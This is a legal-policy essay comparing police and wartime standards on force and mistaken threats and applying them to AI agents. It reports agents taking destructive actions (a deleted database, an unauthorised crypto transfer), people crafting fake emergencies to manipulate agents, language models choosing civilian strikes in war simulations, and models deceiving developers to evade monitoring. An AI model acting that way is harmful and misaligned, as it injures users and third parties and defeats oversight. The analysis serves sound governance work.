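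A harm constraint should also cover emergencies that the agent creates. Suppose an agent moves a clinic's booking system to a new server on a Monday morning and deletes the old copy before testing the new one. The new system fails while patients are waiting, and the only quick repair would overwrite another firm's data. If the constraint covers only that moment, the repair may look necessary, just as Felix's shots did when the courts looked only at the two seconds on the doorsill. But the agent could have done the work on Saturday night and kept the old copy.

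*Barnes* left open what should follow from such a mistake. Forbidding the agent to make any harmful repair would make the patients suffer for something the agent did. A better rule would let it choose the least harmful repair that the emergency justifies, and treat the decision to delete the old copy as a separate violation. The developer should also ensure that training does not reward the rescue while ignoring the deletion. Otherwise an agent could learn that causing an emergency gets it permission for actions the constraint normally rules out.

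Some of these precautions are beyond the agent's control. The humanitarian law institute's account of Article 57 assigns duties to whoever has the authority and ability to carry them out. Under that standard, the developer should supply a test environment and an undo function, and the user should say when an interruption would do the least damage. An agent without an undo function lacks a means of limiting harm, much like the Turkish security forces who had machine guns but no batons or shields.

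New York's combination of clear limits and review is harder to transfer. Police officers care about their careers and know that colleagues may contradict their reports, while an agent may have no comparable motive. But a developer can block some actions outright, which no police chief can do. The accidental shots into the air also show why a developer who wants to know whether a new limit works should examine system logs and the condition of the affected files or accounts, rather than rely on the agent's own report of what it did.

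An AI agent also risks less by holding back than a police officer does. Much of the case for giving police leeway rests on the danger to their lives, which the concurring justices in *Barnes* described at length. An agent has no life to defend and can usually stop and hand the task to a person, even if the work is late as a result. Stopping is a poor option only when the delay would seriously harm someone.

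## Mistaken threats and the investigation of harm

Officials who plan carefully can still mistake a harmless person for a dangerous one. The policing and wartime standards both excuse some of these mistakes, but they differ on how officials should treat doubt before acting and when a state must investigate afterwards.

### The shooting at Stockwell

The main European case on mistaken threats is *Armani Da Silva v. the United Kingdom* (2016), decided by the European Court of Human Rights. On 7 July 2005, four suicide bombers killed 52 people on three underground trains and a bus in London. On 21 July attackers tried again, but their four bombs failed. Police feared another attempt the next morning. By 4.20 am they had linked one suspect, Hussain Osman, to a flat at 21 Scotia Road. Commander John McDowall planned for surveillance officers to watch the building and follow anyone who left until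 a specialist firearms team could stop that person safely.

The surveillance officers were in place soon after 6 am, but the firearms team had still not arrived at 9.33, when Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician, left for work. He lived at number 17, which shared a doorway with number 21. Eight people had already come out that morning, and the police had stopped none of them. An officer in a van thought it "would be worth someone else having a look" at Menezes, so the surveillance officers followed him onto a bus.

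The officers first called him a good possible likeness of Osman and then "not identical". Their log listed him as unidentified. Two of them believed he was not the suspect, but nobody told Commander Cressida Dick, who was in charge of the operation. Staff in the control room thought the team had identified him as the suspect. At 9.59 they asked the team how certain it was, as a percentage. The team replied that it could not give a percentage but thought he was the suspect. The leader of the firearms team remembered hearing on the radio that it was "definitely our man".

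The surveillance leader offered to stop Menezes outside Stockwell underground station. Dick agreed, but when she heard that the firearms team had arrived, she told that team to "stop" him instead, meaning to arrest him. The firearms officers had come from a briefing about "deadly and determined" bombers and thought they had to prevent an explosion. Menezes walked calmly into the station in a thin denim jacket, carrying nothing, and sat down on a train. When he stood up, officers forced him back into his seat, and two members of the firearms team shot him several times in the head.

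### Honest belief and good reasons

Prosecutors charged no individual officer, but they prosecuted the police force as an employer under health and safety law, and it had to pay a fine of £175,000 and costs of £385,000. In January 2008, Patricia Armani Da Silva, Menezes's cousin, complained to the European Court about the decision not to prosecute any individual. She argued that English law let the two officers who shot Menezes rely on an honest belief even if it was unreasonable, and that the authorities therefore never properly decided whether the killing was justified. The family later settled a separate civil claim against the police.

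In *McCann*, the court had accepted force based on an honest but mistaken belief "perceived, for good reasons, to be valid at the time". In *Armani Da Silva*, the court had to decide what "for good reasons" adds. The majority held that reasonableness is evidence of honesty rather than a separate requirement. If an officer had no good reasons for a belief from his own point of view, judges will find it hard to accept that he really held it. The court noted that it had never found a violation because an honestly held belief lacked good reasons.

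An officer may rely on the facts as he honestly believed them to be, but his force must still be proportionate to the threat he perceived. For example, an officer who honestly expects a punch may not shoot. English law applied the same two-part test, and the court held by 13 votes to 4 that the United Kingdom had not violated its duty to investigate.

Three of the dissenters, Judges Karakaş, Wojtyczek and Dedov, read *McCann* as requiring both an honest belief and objective grounds for it. In their view, force against an imagined threat is never absolutely necessary. They thought an officer should escape punishment only if the mistake was justified, and that investigators should have examined whether it was justified for everyone involved, including the commanders. They also argued that the police had created the apparent danger by letting Menezes reach the underground. In a separate dissent,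 Judge López Guerra was more concerned with the people who had planned the operation and briefed the officers who fired than with those officers themselves. He found it hard to understand how an institution could be guilty while none of its members was responsible, since organisations act only through people.

The dissenters' reading fits the wording of *McCann* better, because "for good reasons" adds little if an honest belief is enough. But the majority's result is much easier to defend for the two gunmen, who had seconds to act on what others had told them, than for the commanders, who had half an hour. This case did not settle whether the killing itself violated the right to life, because the applicant complained only about what followed it.

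The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a British public body, told the court that police in England and Wales had shot dead 55 people between 1990 and 2014, and that no court had convicted an armed officer since 1990. The judges answered that British police very rarely fire their guns. This rarity explains why there are few cases but not why none ended in a conviction, though many of the shootings may have been justified.

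The rules for disciplining officers have moved between requiring an honest belief and requiring a reasonable one. In 2023, the UK Supreme Court held that a panel may find misconduct if an officer's honest belief was unreasonable. *Recommendations by Tim Godwin and Adrian Fulford to the Lord Chancellor* reviewed that rule for the government. The government then announced, in *Rule change to support police facing dangerous situations*, that an honest belief would again be enough, so that officers would not be penalised for genuine mistakes under pressure.

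### Doubt in war

Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for places that normally serve civilians, such as homes and schools. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption. When the United Kingdom joined the Protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the duty to protect troops. The US Defense Department's manual on the law of war rejected the presumption until 2023.

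The wartime rule can be stricter than the policing standard. Some experts in Gaggioli's report think wartime rules bar soldiers at a checkpoint from attacking an unidentified driver at all, while the policing standard would allow force if he appeared to be about to kill someone. This is because wartime rules usually permit an attack based on who the target is, while the policing standard permits force based on what the person seems to be doing.

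A commander who decides wrongly when in doubt has not necessarily broken the law, because courts judge him on the information he had at the time. In 1944, the German general Lothar Rendulic had his troops destroy much of northern Norway to slow a Soviet pursuit that turned out to be far weaker than he feared. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on this charge in 1948 because, given the situation as he saw it, he could honestly have thought the destruction necessary. The later *Galić* test is stricter, because it depends on what a reasonably well-informed attacker would have expected.

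The modern allowance for mistakes is still generous. On 29 August 2021, three days after a bombing at Kabul airport, American forces followed a white Toyota around the city for about eight hours. They mistook containers of water for explosives and fired a missile that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The US Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon punished nobody. Much as in London, people under threat of another attack had become too sure that a man they were watching was a threat.

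### Whether an AI agent should get the same allowance

The European Court excuses honest mistakes because a stricter rule would put an unrealistic burden on officers and might lead to deaths, including their own. An AI agent has no life to defend, and it can check several records in the time an officer needs to draw a gun. Some emergencies leave it little time, but its mistakes in them are unlikely to come from fear.

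An AI agent may be easier to deceive than a police officer, however. Menezes did nothing to make the police think he was a bomber. But someone who invents an emergency to get a rival locked out of an account can test the story on a copy of the same model and revise it until it works. That story will probably fool other copies too.

The honest-belief test, which courts use to decide whether to punish a person after the event, would also do almost nothing to limit harm by AI agents. An agent that acts on its own conclusions would always pass, however poor the evidence. No one can reliably establish what a model "believed" either, since its written reasoning may leave out what determined its action.

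The opposite rule, which counts every false alarm as a violation, would be no better, because agents trained on it would learn to ignore emergencies, including real ones. The dissenters' approach is more useful. It allows an agent to act on a mistaken view if the information it had, or could have obtained in time, gave objectively good grounds for that view. This allowance should narrow as the possible harm grows and as the agent has more time to check.

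Whether the agent followed its constraint is separate from who compensates the victim. In the Menezes case, a court convicted the police as an organisation even though prosecutors could not make a case against any individual. A developer or operator could similarly be liable for a customer's loss without proof of a guilty state of mind, which would avoid much of the responsibility gap that critics of autonomous weapons fear. López Guerra's objection still applies, because if only the company pays, the people who approved a careless design may never have to explain it.

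### A thousand false alarms

Even agents with a low error rate can raise mostly false alarms when real emergencies are rare. Suppose a pension company's agents handle a million customer requests, and in ten of them a criminal has taken over the account and is about to empty it. If the agents detect 99% of these emergencies and raise a false alarm in only 0.1% of ordinary requests, they will raise about ten true alarms (9.9 on average) and about 1,000 false ones.

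The chance that an alarm is true is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of requests that are real emergencies, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. With *p* = 0.00001, *d* = 0.99 and *f* = 0.001, the result is about 1%. The agents are right about 99.9% of all requests, yet 99 out of 100 people they suspect are innocent.

This happens because real emergencies are so rare. If 30% of the requests were fraudulent, as might be true of payments already flagged by another system, the same agents' alarms would be right 99.8% of the time. Some of the experts in Geneva similarly said that soldiers at checkpoints may resort to lethal force sooner where attacks are frequent, because an attack is then more likely. But a general state of alert can mislead people about the danger any one person poses. London was in serious danger on 22 July 2005, yet at least nine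 people walked out of the doorway that police were watching.

How the agents should respond to an alarm depends on the harm each response causes. In this example, where all the figures are invented, an emergency costs the customer $100,000 if nobody stops it. Locking the account prevents the whole loss but costs an innocent customer $2,000 in missed payments and trouble. Delaying withdrawals for a day prevents 80% of the loss and costs an innocent customer $50. An independent check, such as a call to a number the company already has, clears 95% of false alarms and confirms 95% of real ones. A second copy of the same model also confirms 95% of real emergencies but clears only half of the false alarms, because it repeats many of the first copy's mistakes. The table leaves out the cost of the checks and the inconvenience to customers whose accounts really are under attack.

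| Response | Innocent customers affected | Expected harm per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore every alarm | 0 | $1,000,000 |
| Lock the account at every alarm | 1,000 locked out | $2,010,000 |
| Lock only after an independent check | 50 locked out | $159,500 |
| Lock only after a check by a copy of the same model | 500 locked out | $1,059,500 |
| Delay withdrawals at every alarm | 1,000 delayed | $258,000 |

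Locking every suspected account does twice as much harm as ignoring every alarm. If an alarm has a 1% chance of being a real emergency, a lock prevents about $980 of expected loss but does about $1,980 of expected harm to an innocent customer. A delay prevents about $780 of expected loss and costs about $50, so it is justified even though the agent is almost certainly wrong about the threat. The same evidence can therefore justify a mild response but not a harsh one.

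The independent check gives the best result in the table, although only 16% of the alarms it confirms are real. It is also the response most sensitive to time. If half the money disappeared before the check finished, the expected harm would rise to about $630,000, and an immediate delay would be better. The check by a second copy is slightly worse than doing nothing, so a developer who wants a second opinion should get it from a person, a different kind of system or a new source of information.

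In practice, nobody would know these rates exactly. Ten emergencies are too few to measure the detection rate well, and a false-alarm rate measured on ordinary requests does not apply to messages written to fool the agent. If criminals sent 1,000 such messages and half of them worked, they would add 500 false alarms. The control room in London sensibly asked for a percentage. When nobody could give one, the police should have become more cautious about shooting. An agent that cannot get an estimate should likewise choose a step it can reverse.

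### Investigation under human rights law and in war

The right to life includes a duty to investigate, because a ban on arbitrary killing would achieve little if nobody examined how officials used lethal force. In *Armani Da Silva*, the European Court held that investigators must be independent of the people involved, both formally and in practice. They must secure the evidence, follow every obvious line of inquiry and be able to determine whether the force was justified and who was responsible. They must also work promptly, involve the victim's family and allow some public scrutiny. The state does not have to obtain a conviction, but an inadequate investigation violates the right to life even if the killing was lawful.

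The Minnesota Protocol explains how to meet these requirements. UN experts wrote the first version in 1991, and the UN human rights office issued a revision dated 2016. The protocol covers suspicious deaths that officials may have caused and deaths in custody. It gives detailed guidance on protecting the scene, interviewing witnesses, performing autopsies and recording who has handled each piece of evidence. Courts and investigators use it as a benchmark, although it is not a treaty.

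The Menezes inquiry met some of these requirements better than others. The Independent Police Complaints Commission took nearly 890 witness statements and kept the family informed. But the head of the London police at first refused to refer the case to the commission, which began work only five days after the shooting. The two officers who shot Menezes wrote their statements together, after learning that he was innocent, and described a "bulky" jacket that he was not wearing. A surveillance log went back to the team that had written it, and someone may have changed an entry to say that Menezes was not the suspect. The court found that these problems had not damaged the investigation as a whole, though the three dissenters thought they might have.

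Under the law of war, the duty to investigate is narrower. Gaggioli explains that it mainly covers suspected war crimes and certain deaths in captivity, though commanders must also act on violations by their subordinates. Most of the experts in Geneva thought this law should prevail during a conflict, because investigating every death would be impractical and many deaths in war are lawful. But some of them pointed out that an army often cannot tell whether civilian deaths were excessive without looking into the attack, so it cannot know whether it has to investigate.

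The European Court took the stricter approach in *Al-Skeini and Others v. United Kingdom* (2011), which concerned civilians who died during the British occupation of southern Iraq. Soldiers had shot some of them because they mistakenly believed an attack was imminent. The court acknowledged the danger, the language barrier and the shortage of pathologists, but found that the investigations into five of the deaths were inadequate. The revised Minnesota Protocol takes a middle course. It recommends an assessment whenever an attack appears to have caused casualties, and requires a full investigation if there are reasonable grounds to suspect a war crime.

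Policing is the better model for AI agents in civilian life because most of the reasons for the narrower wartime duty don't apply. Booking travel or managing pensions does not normally harm bystanders, and nobody has to collect evidence under fire. The effort put into an inquiry should depend on how serious the harm is, since fully investigating every misplaced file would be wasteful. But even a small mistake can deserve attention if thousands of copies of the agent are likely to repeat it.

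### The records an agent would have to leave

British prosecutors complained of an "almost complete absence of any worthwhile contemporaneous records" in the Menezes case. The police had not recorded key briefings and decisions, and the participants' accounts conflicted. Operators of AI agents can avoid this problem by deciding in advance which records to keep.

An investigator would need to know what information the agent received and where it came from, what checks it made, what options it considered, what action it took and what approval, if any, a person gave. The record should include evidence against the agent's conclusion, since the doubts of two surveillance officers never reached Dick. It should also identify the model version and the instructions the model was given. The operator should store all of this as events happen, somewhere the agent cannot change it. An explanation the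 agent produces afterwards is weak evidence, like a statement an officer writes after learning that the victim was innocent.

Software has a large advantage over a human witness because an investigator can give the same model the same information again, change one detail, such as the sender of a message, and see whether the mistake recurs. This works only if the developer has kept that version of the model, and the investigator may need to repeat the test several times because the answers can vary. The records will contain private information about customers and bystanders. The European Court accepts that investigators may withhold sensitive police material from the public if the family gets the access it needs in some other way, and a similar arrangement could work for these records.

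### What the new AI incident laws leave out

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's text.

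New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred or have facts that support a reasonable belief that it has. If there is imminent danger, they will have 24 hours. Large developers that fail to report face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but victims have no right to sue under the law.

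Both laws are mainly about catastrophes. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report actual harm from such a risk. They must also report deaths or injuries that result from loss of control of a model or from unauthorised access to its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Even if no one is injured, they must report a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's definitions are similar, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley.

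Most of the harms that agents have caused so far fall outside these definitions. Replit's database deletion and the $450,000 cryptocurrency transfer are far below the financial threshold. So is the combined $2 million loss of the 1,000 pension customers in the example above. Even a fatal mistake like the one at Stockwell might not count. If an agent misidentified one innocent man and he died as a result, the developer could argue that it never lost control of the model, because the agent was doing its assigned task. The reporting duty also falls on the model's developer, although the business that runs the agent will often learn of the harm first.

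Neither law requires an investigation like the one human rights law demands. California's office must review developers' reports, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public will see only anonymised yearly summaries. Victims may never find out that a report exists, though there is good reason to keep some details secret, such as a security flaw that others could exploit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a campaign group's critique, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

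California is already reconsidering its AI safety law. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI, and that state senator Scott Wiener called this a mistake. OpenAI itself had asked for an amendment "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In November, the state released its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

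Stricter rules on catastrophes would still not cover the pension customers. A law that did would have to require the companies that run agents to report serious harm to individuals and to count smaller harms, such as wrongful lockouts. A single customer's complaint looks like bad luck, but a monthly total of 1,000 lockouts, only ten of them in real emergencies, would show that the agents were almost always wrong to lock customers out.

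## Weapons and robots that decide for themselves

Lawyers have already compared the policing and wartime standards for one kind of machine, the autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. An example is a drone that circles over a battlefield, searches for targets with its sensors and fires a missile at what it finds. Most of the debate concerns war, but some writers have also considered whether police could ever use such a weapon. Those who have compared the two uses mostly find it harder to justify in policing.

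### Why policing is the harder case

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings from 2010 to 2016, made the main argument in 2016. He said that police, unlike soldiers, have a duty to protect the public, and that human rights law demands more personal judgement than the law of war does. An officer has to decide whether a particular person is endangering someone's life at that moment and whether anything short of force would stop him, whereas a soldier may attack someone because he is an enemy fighter.

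Heyns concluded that weapons without "meaningful human control" should have no role in law enforcement. The phrase has no agreed definition, but it roughly means that people are involved closely enough in a use of force to decide on it and answer for it. But Heyns thought a machine could extend an officer's abilities as long as the officer stayed in control, and that the officer should then meet a higher standard because he had more control.

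Brehm (2017) argues in *Defending the Boundary*, a study for the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, that the law of war permits more use of autonomous weapons than human rights law does. The law of war sometimes lets an army attack anything in a category, such as enemy tanks, so an army could lawfully use a machine that recognises the category reliably. Human rights law leaves extremely little room for such a machine because it requires a decision about each individual. Brehm adds that even in combat, commanders must keep control over every attack and limit its area and duration, so that they notice when circumstances change. Outside combat, a person must be actively engaged in every use of force.

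The European Court of Human Rights has considered a crude weapon of this kind. East Germany fitted its border fence with devices that fired metal fragments at anyone who touched a wire. In *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001), the court upheld the convictions of senior East German officials over deaths at the border, and condemned the mines and firing devices partly because their effect was automatic and indiscriminate. Unlike the wire, a modern sensor could tell a child from a soldier. But people who climb fences to leave a country usually don't endanger anyone's life, and the device would still have to establish that a particular person did before firing.

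Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) applies the policing rules to autonomous weapons. A machine would have to read tone of voice and facial expressions to judge necessity, weigh a suspect's mental state and demands in unforeseen situations to judge proportionality, and calm people down to make force a last resort. Protests would be particularly difficult, because peaceful marchers may wear gas masks or carry mock weapons, and someone who hits back in self-defence can look like the attacker. The UN Human Rights Committee said in 2020 that police must never use fully autonomous weapons against people at an assembly.

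Some of these objections are predictions about technology, and they may turn out to be wrong. Human Rights Watch thought it unlikely that a machine could defuse a standoff as a human can, but AI models can now hold long and fluent conversations. Nobody knows whether a frightened person would trust a machine that was pointing a gun at them. Human Rights Watch also co-founded Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty against these weapons, so its report is a work of advocacy.

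A more durable objection is that the machine changes the situation it has to assess. A man who meets an armed robot may not know how to surrender to it. He may freeze, back away or reach for his phone, and the robot may classify these reactions as a threat. Better sensors would not remove this problem, but it might go away once people learned how such machines behave.

### The robots in Dallas and San Francisco

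On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, an army reserve veteran, shot and killed five police officers during a protest march in Dallas, Texas. Police cornered him in a college building and negotiated with him for about two hours. He said he wanted to kill more officers and that he had planted bombs. Police then attached about a pound of explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, steered it close to him and set off the charge, which killed him. This was probably the first time American police had killed someone with a robot. The police chief, David Brown, said other options would have exposed officers to grave danger. A grand jury declined to charge anyone.

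Officers steered the robot by remote control and detonated the charge themselves, so the robot made no decisions. The case still helps illustrate the question of last resort. Brown's reason was a good reason not to storm the building, but it does not show that police had to kill Johnson at that moment. Johnson was armed and had just killed five people, but he was cornered, and the robot could approach him without risk to anyone. A court applying the absolute necessity test would have asked why the police could not wait longer or send in the robot with tear gas. The police may have had good answers, since gas does not reliably stop a man with a rifle and Johnson might have broken out. Grand jury proceedings are secret, so the public does not know how the jurors weighed these alternatives.

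In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors tried to set a rule in advance, voting 8 to 3 to let police kill with robots if there was an imminent risk to life and officers had tried or ruled out other options. Only a few senior officers could authorise it. The police department said it had no plans to fit its robots with guns but might attach explosives. The policy as written was quite close to the policing standard, but it still caused an outcry. A week later the board reversed itself and banned deadly force by robots for the time being.

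San Francisco's robots were also remotely controlled. Alexander Blanchard's article *Autonomous Force Beyond Armed Conflict* (2023) criticises press coverage that confused them with autonomous weapons, and concludes that the two should be distinguished because their ethical and legal implications differ. Blanchard adds that the confusion raises the question of what should follow if a police force did ask for an autonomous weapon.

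Remote control also raises problems. According to Common Dreams (2014), Heyns told the UN General Assembly that when officers are less personally involved in using force, it becomes less clear who is responsible if something goes wrong. His report also warned that police may rely on the label "less lethal" instead of checking whether they are using more force than they need. The research on Tasers gives some support to this warning.

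### A machine that has nothing to fear

The best argument for armed machines in policing starts from the fact that much lawful police violence is self-defence. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a robot needs no instinct for self-preservation, so it does not have to shoot first when it is unsure.

The absolute necessity test would sometimes forbid a machine to kill where it might allow police officers to. Suppose a man with a knife has locked himself in an empty flat. Officers who go in may have to shoot him if he runs at them, but a machine sent in their place would put only itself in danger. Police may not kill to protect property, so the machine may not kill him even if he is about to wreck it. It can block the door, wait all night or use a net. The advantage of having no life to defend largely disappears if the man is holding a hostage, because the machine would then have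 to judge a threat to somebody else.

However, a remotely controlled robot has the same advantage, since its operator is not in danger either. Someone who wants the machine to decide for itself also has to argue that it would judge better than the operator or that no operator could react in time.

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) makes the first of these arguments about war. He objects that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees clearly and reasons calmly. Real soldiers have cognitive and social biases, get tired, and act out of fear and anger. The mistaken drone strike in Kabul in 2021 was a failure of this human kind. Heller also discusses "meaningful human certification", under which people would approve a weapon before its use instead of controlling each attack. But human weakness does not show that a machine would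 do better, and certification is reliable only if the tests behind it are.

In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), Heyns asked whether better performance would make human rights count in favour of autonomous weapons. He answered that the rights to life and dignity would still forbid full autonomy. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that a machine reduces its target to data points and cannot understand the value of the life it takes.

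This disagreement is about values, so evidence about error rates will not resolve it. If machines made fewer fatal mistakes than people, Heyns's position would lead to more deaths, and those victims have a claim to dignity too. But most people would probably object to letting a machine pass death sentences, even if it made fewer mistakes than judges. The dignity argument is most convincing where nobody has to act within seconds and a person could easily make the decision.

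### Using all the force the law allows

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argue that an autonomous weapon could make war less humane even if it followed the law of war better than soldiers do. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, so a soldier who has a tired enemy conscript in his sights may let him go. An autonomous weapon would "systematically apply force to the full extent legally authorized".

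Suppose an army could lawfully carry out 1,000 strikes, each with two expected civilian deaths. Officers hold back from 300 of them, out of mercy or doubt, so the expected total is 1,400 deaths. A machine that never held back would cause 2,000. If it were also more precise and caused 20% fewer deaths per strike, the total would still be 1,600. It would have to be at least 30% more precise just to match the officers, even though every strike in both cases was lawful. (These figures are invented, and nobody knows how often officers hold back.)

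An army could set tighter limits on the machine than the law does, as many armies already do for their soldiers. That would reduce deaths, but it would not fully meet Shany and Shereshevsky's objection. They think that the freedom to refrain is itself part of human dignity, and that a limit set months earlier is not a choice about the person in front of the weapon. Their argument assumes that human discretion tends towards mercy, but soldiers sometimes use more force than the law allows, and a machine that never did so would save lives.

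Shany and Shereshevsky conclude that the law should require meaningful human control, and find more support for this in human rights law than in the law of war. They suggest that human rights law could prevail as the more specific law on concerns that the drafters of the law of war did not anticipate. This argument is less convincing, because the drafters of the main human rights treaties did not anticipate autonomous weapons either. They also examine systems that only recommend targets, where an officer formally decides but may defer too readily to the machine.

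This argument about war also helps explain why the choice of standard matters for machines. The wartime standard can permit far more harm than is needed to do the job. The policing standard permits much less excess harm, because officials may use no more force than is absolutely necessary. A machine that always did as much harm as the law allowed would therefore do far less damage under police rules.

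### Language models as commanders

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, simulated wars in which language models chose the targets themselves. The study tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1. In each simulation, six copies of one model played six unnamed countries in a 14-turn air war. On every turn, each country chose three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. The list included five strikes on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

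Each model went through 30 simulations, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. Drinkall assigned each strike on a dual-use or civilian target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on the average of three real attacks. These estimates ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 | LLaMA 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes on civilian targets per simulation | 1.50 | 0.90 | 3.47 |
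| Simulations with at least one such strike | About a third | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| Strikes on dual-use targets per simulation | 16.83 | 14.77 | 17.43 |
| Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 13.4 | 12.5 | 24.9 |
| The same, turns 10–14 | 22.0 | 23.3 | 37.4 |

Each simulation involved 252 choices (six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns), so even LLaMA 3.1 chose a civilian target only about 1.4% of the time. That rate is not very reassuring, because deliberately attacking civilians is unlawful whatever the military advantage, and the models could always have chosen another action. Strikes on dual-use targets can be lawful if they are proportionate. The number of civilian strikes differed clearly only between LLaMA 3.1 and Gemini 2.5, and it did not vary significantly by region.

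All three models accepted more expected deaths per strike late in the simulation than at the start, and civilian strikes also became more frequent. This rise over time is probably the most important result, and a test with a single question for each model about the law of war would not have shown it.

The experiment has serious limits, most of which Drinkall acknowledges. Half of the actions on the list were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression. There were no human players, so nobody can tell whether officers would have done better. The models may also behave differently when the situation looks like a game. The models are also old (GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.1 date from 2024), and Drinkall did not test any Claude model or the current leading systems, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The results are therefore weak evidence of how an agent built on one of those would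 act.

### The UN talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers. After three years of work, a group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. ThePrint reports that the group called in its draft text for "context appropriate human judgment and control" to ensure the weapons comply with the law of war.

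The convention's members then met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 21 November, opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate for a binding treaty, because decisions need the consent of all 128 member states. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law was sufficient. The members instead told the experts to draft an "international instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

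The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The ICRC's law blog post of 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), called for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Support for a treaty is broad. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* appeared halfway through the conference, but Jurist notes that the campaign's count includes states that are only open to negotiating a treaty.

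Even a strong treaty from these talks might not cover the police, because the convention is about weapons in armed conflict. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that also applies to law enforcement, negotiated in a forum that decides by vote. Until such a treaty exists, the limits on autonomous force by police come mainly from human rights law, even though the case against autonomous force is strongest in policing.

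### What carries over to agents without weapons

Several of these arguments also apply to AI agents that don't use lethal force. Brehm's distinction between categories and individuals, for example, applies to any agent that acts against people it suspects of wrongdoing. Suppose a shop's agent refuses refunds to everyone in a postcode with a high rate of fraud. It treats honest customers as suspects because of where they live, much as a soldier may attack a man because of the group he belongs to. Asking everyone in that postcode for a receipt might be acceptable, since the harm is small, but closing someone's account should require evidence about that customer.

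The argument that a machine has nothing to fear also applies to AI agents. An agent therefore has no counterpart to a police officer's right of self-defence, even if another program is about to overwrite its work or a user wants to shut it down. Only harm to people should count. If losing a file would matter to its owner, the agent should weigh that loss against the harm that saving the file would do to others. As with the police robot, this does not show that the agent should decide alone, since an agent that can wait can usually also ask first.

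The dignity argument is weaker for agents without weapons, because losing a restaurant table to a machine's decision does little to offend a person's dignity. The argument is stronger when an agent can cut off someone's wages or medical care. That person could reasonably demand that a human hear their objection, even if the agent is usually right.

Drinkall's results suggest testing agents on long tasks, because an agent that is careful in its first few steps may accept more harm later. A developer could also adapt the method to the policing standard by giving the agent a mild and a harsh way to reach the same goal at every step, and counting how often it picks the harsh one when the mild one would have worked.

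Shany and Shereshevsky's objection probably matters most for ordinary AI agents, because people who write rules for other people rely on them not to use every permission. Suppose a company lets its assistants move another firm's delivery slot if that costs the firm less than $20. Human assistants do this in only a tenth of the permitted cases, because they find it rude, while AI agents do it every time. Over a million permitted cases, with an average loss of $10, switching from human assistants to agents raises the cost to other firms from $1 million to $10 million under the same rule. A developer who copies a limit written for people should set it lower, or require the agent to choose the less harmful option even when a more harmful one is within the limit.

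## What AI developers' rules now require of agents

Large AI developers already publish limits on the harm their models may cause. OpenAI has a Model Spec, Microsoft has a draft code of conduct, and Anthropic has a constitution. Much of what these documents require of agents resembles the policing standard, but only partly, and models do not always follow them.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The version released on 27 October 2025 gives every rule a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025). "Root" rules rank highest, and no customer can override them. Most of them prohibit actions such as contributing to a catastrophe, directly causing physical harm or breaking the law. OpenAI's system messages rank next, followed by instructions from businesses that build products on the model, and then those from users.

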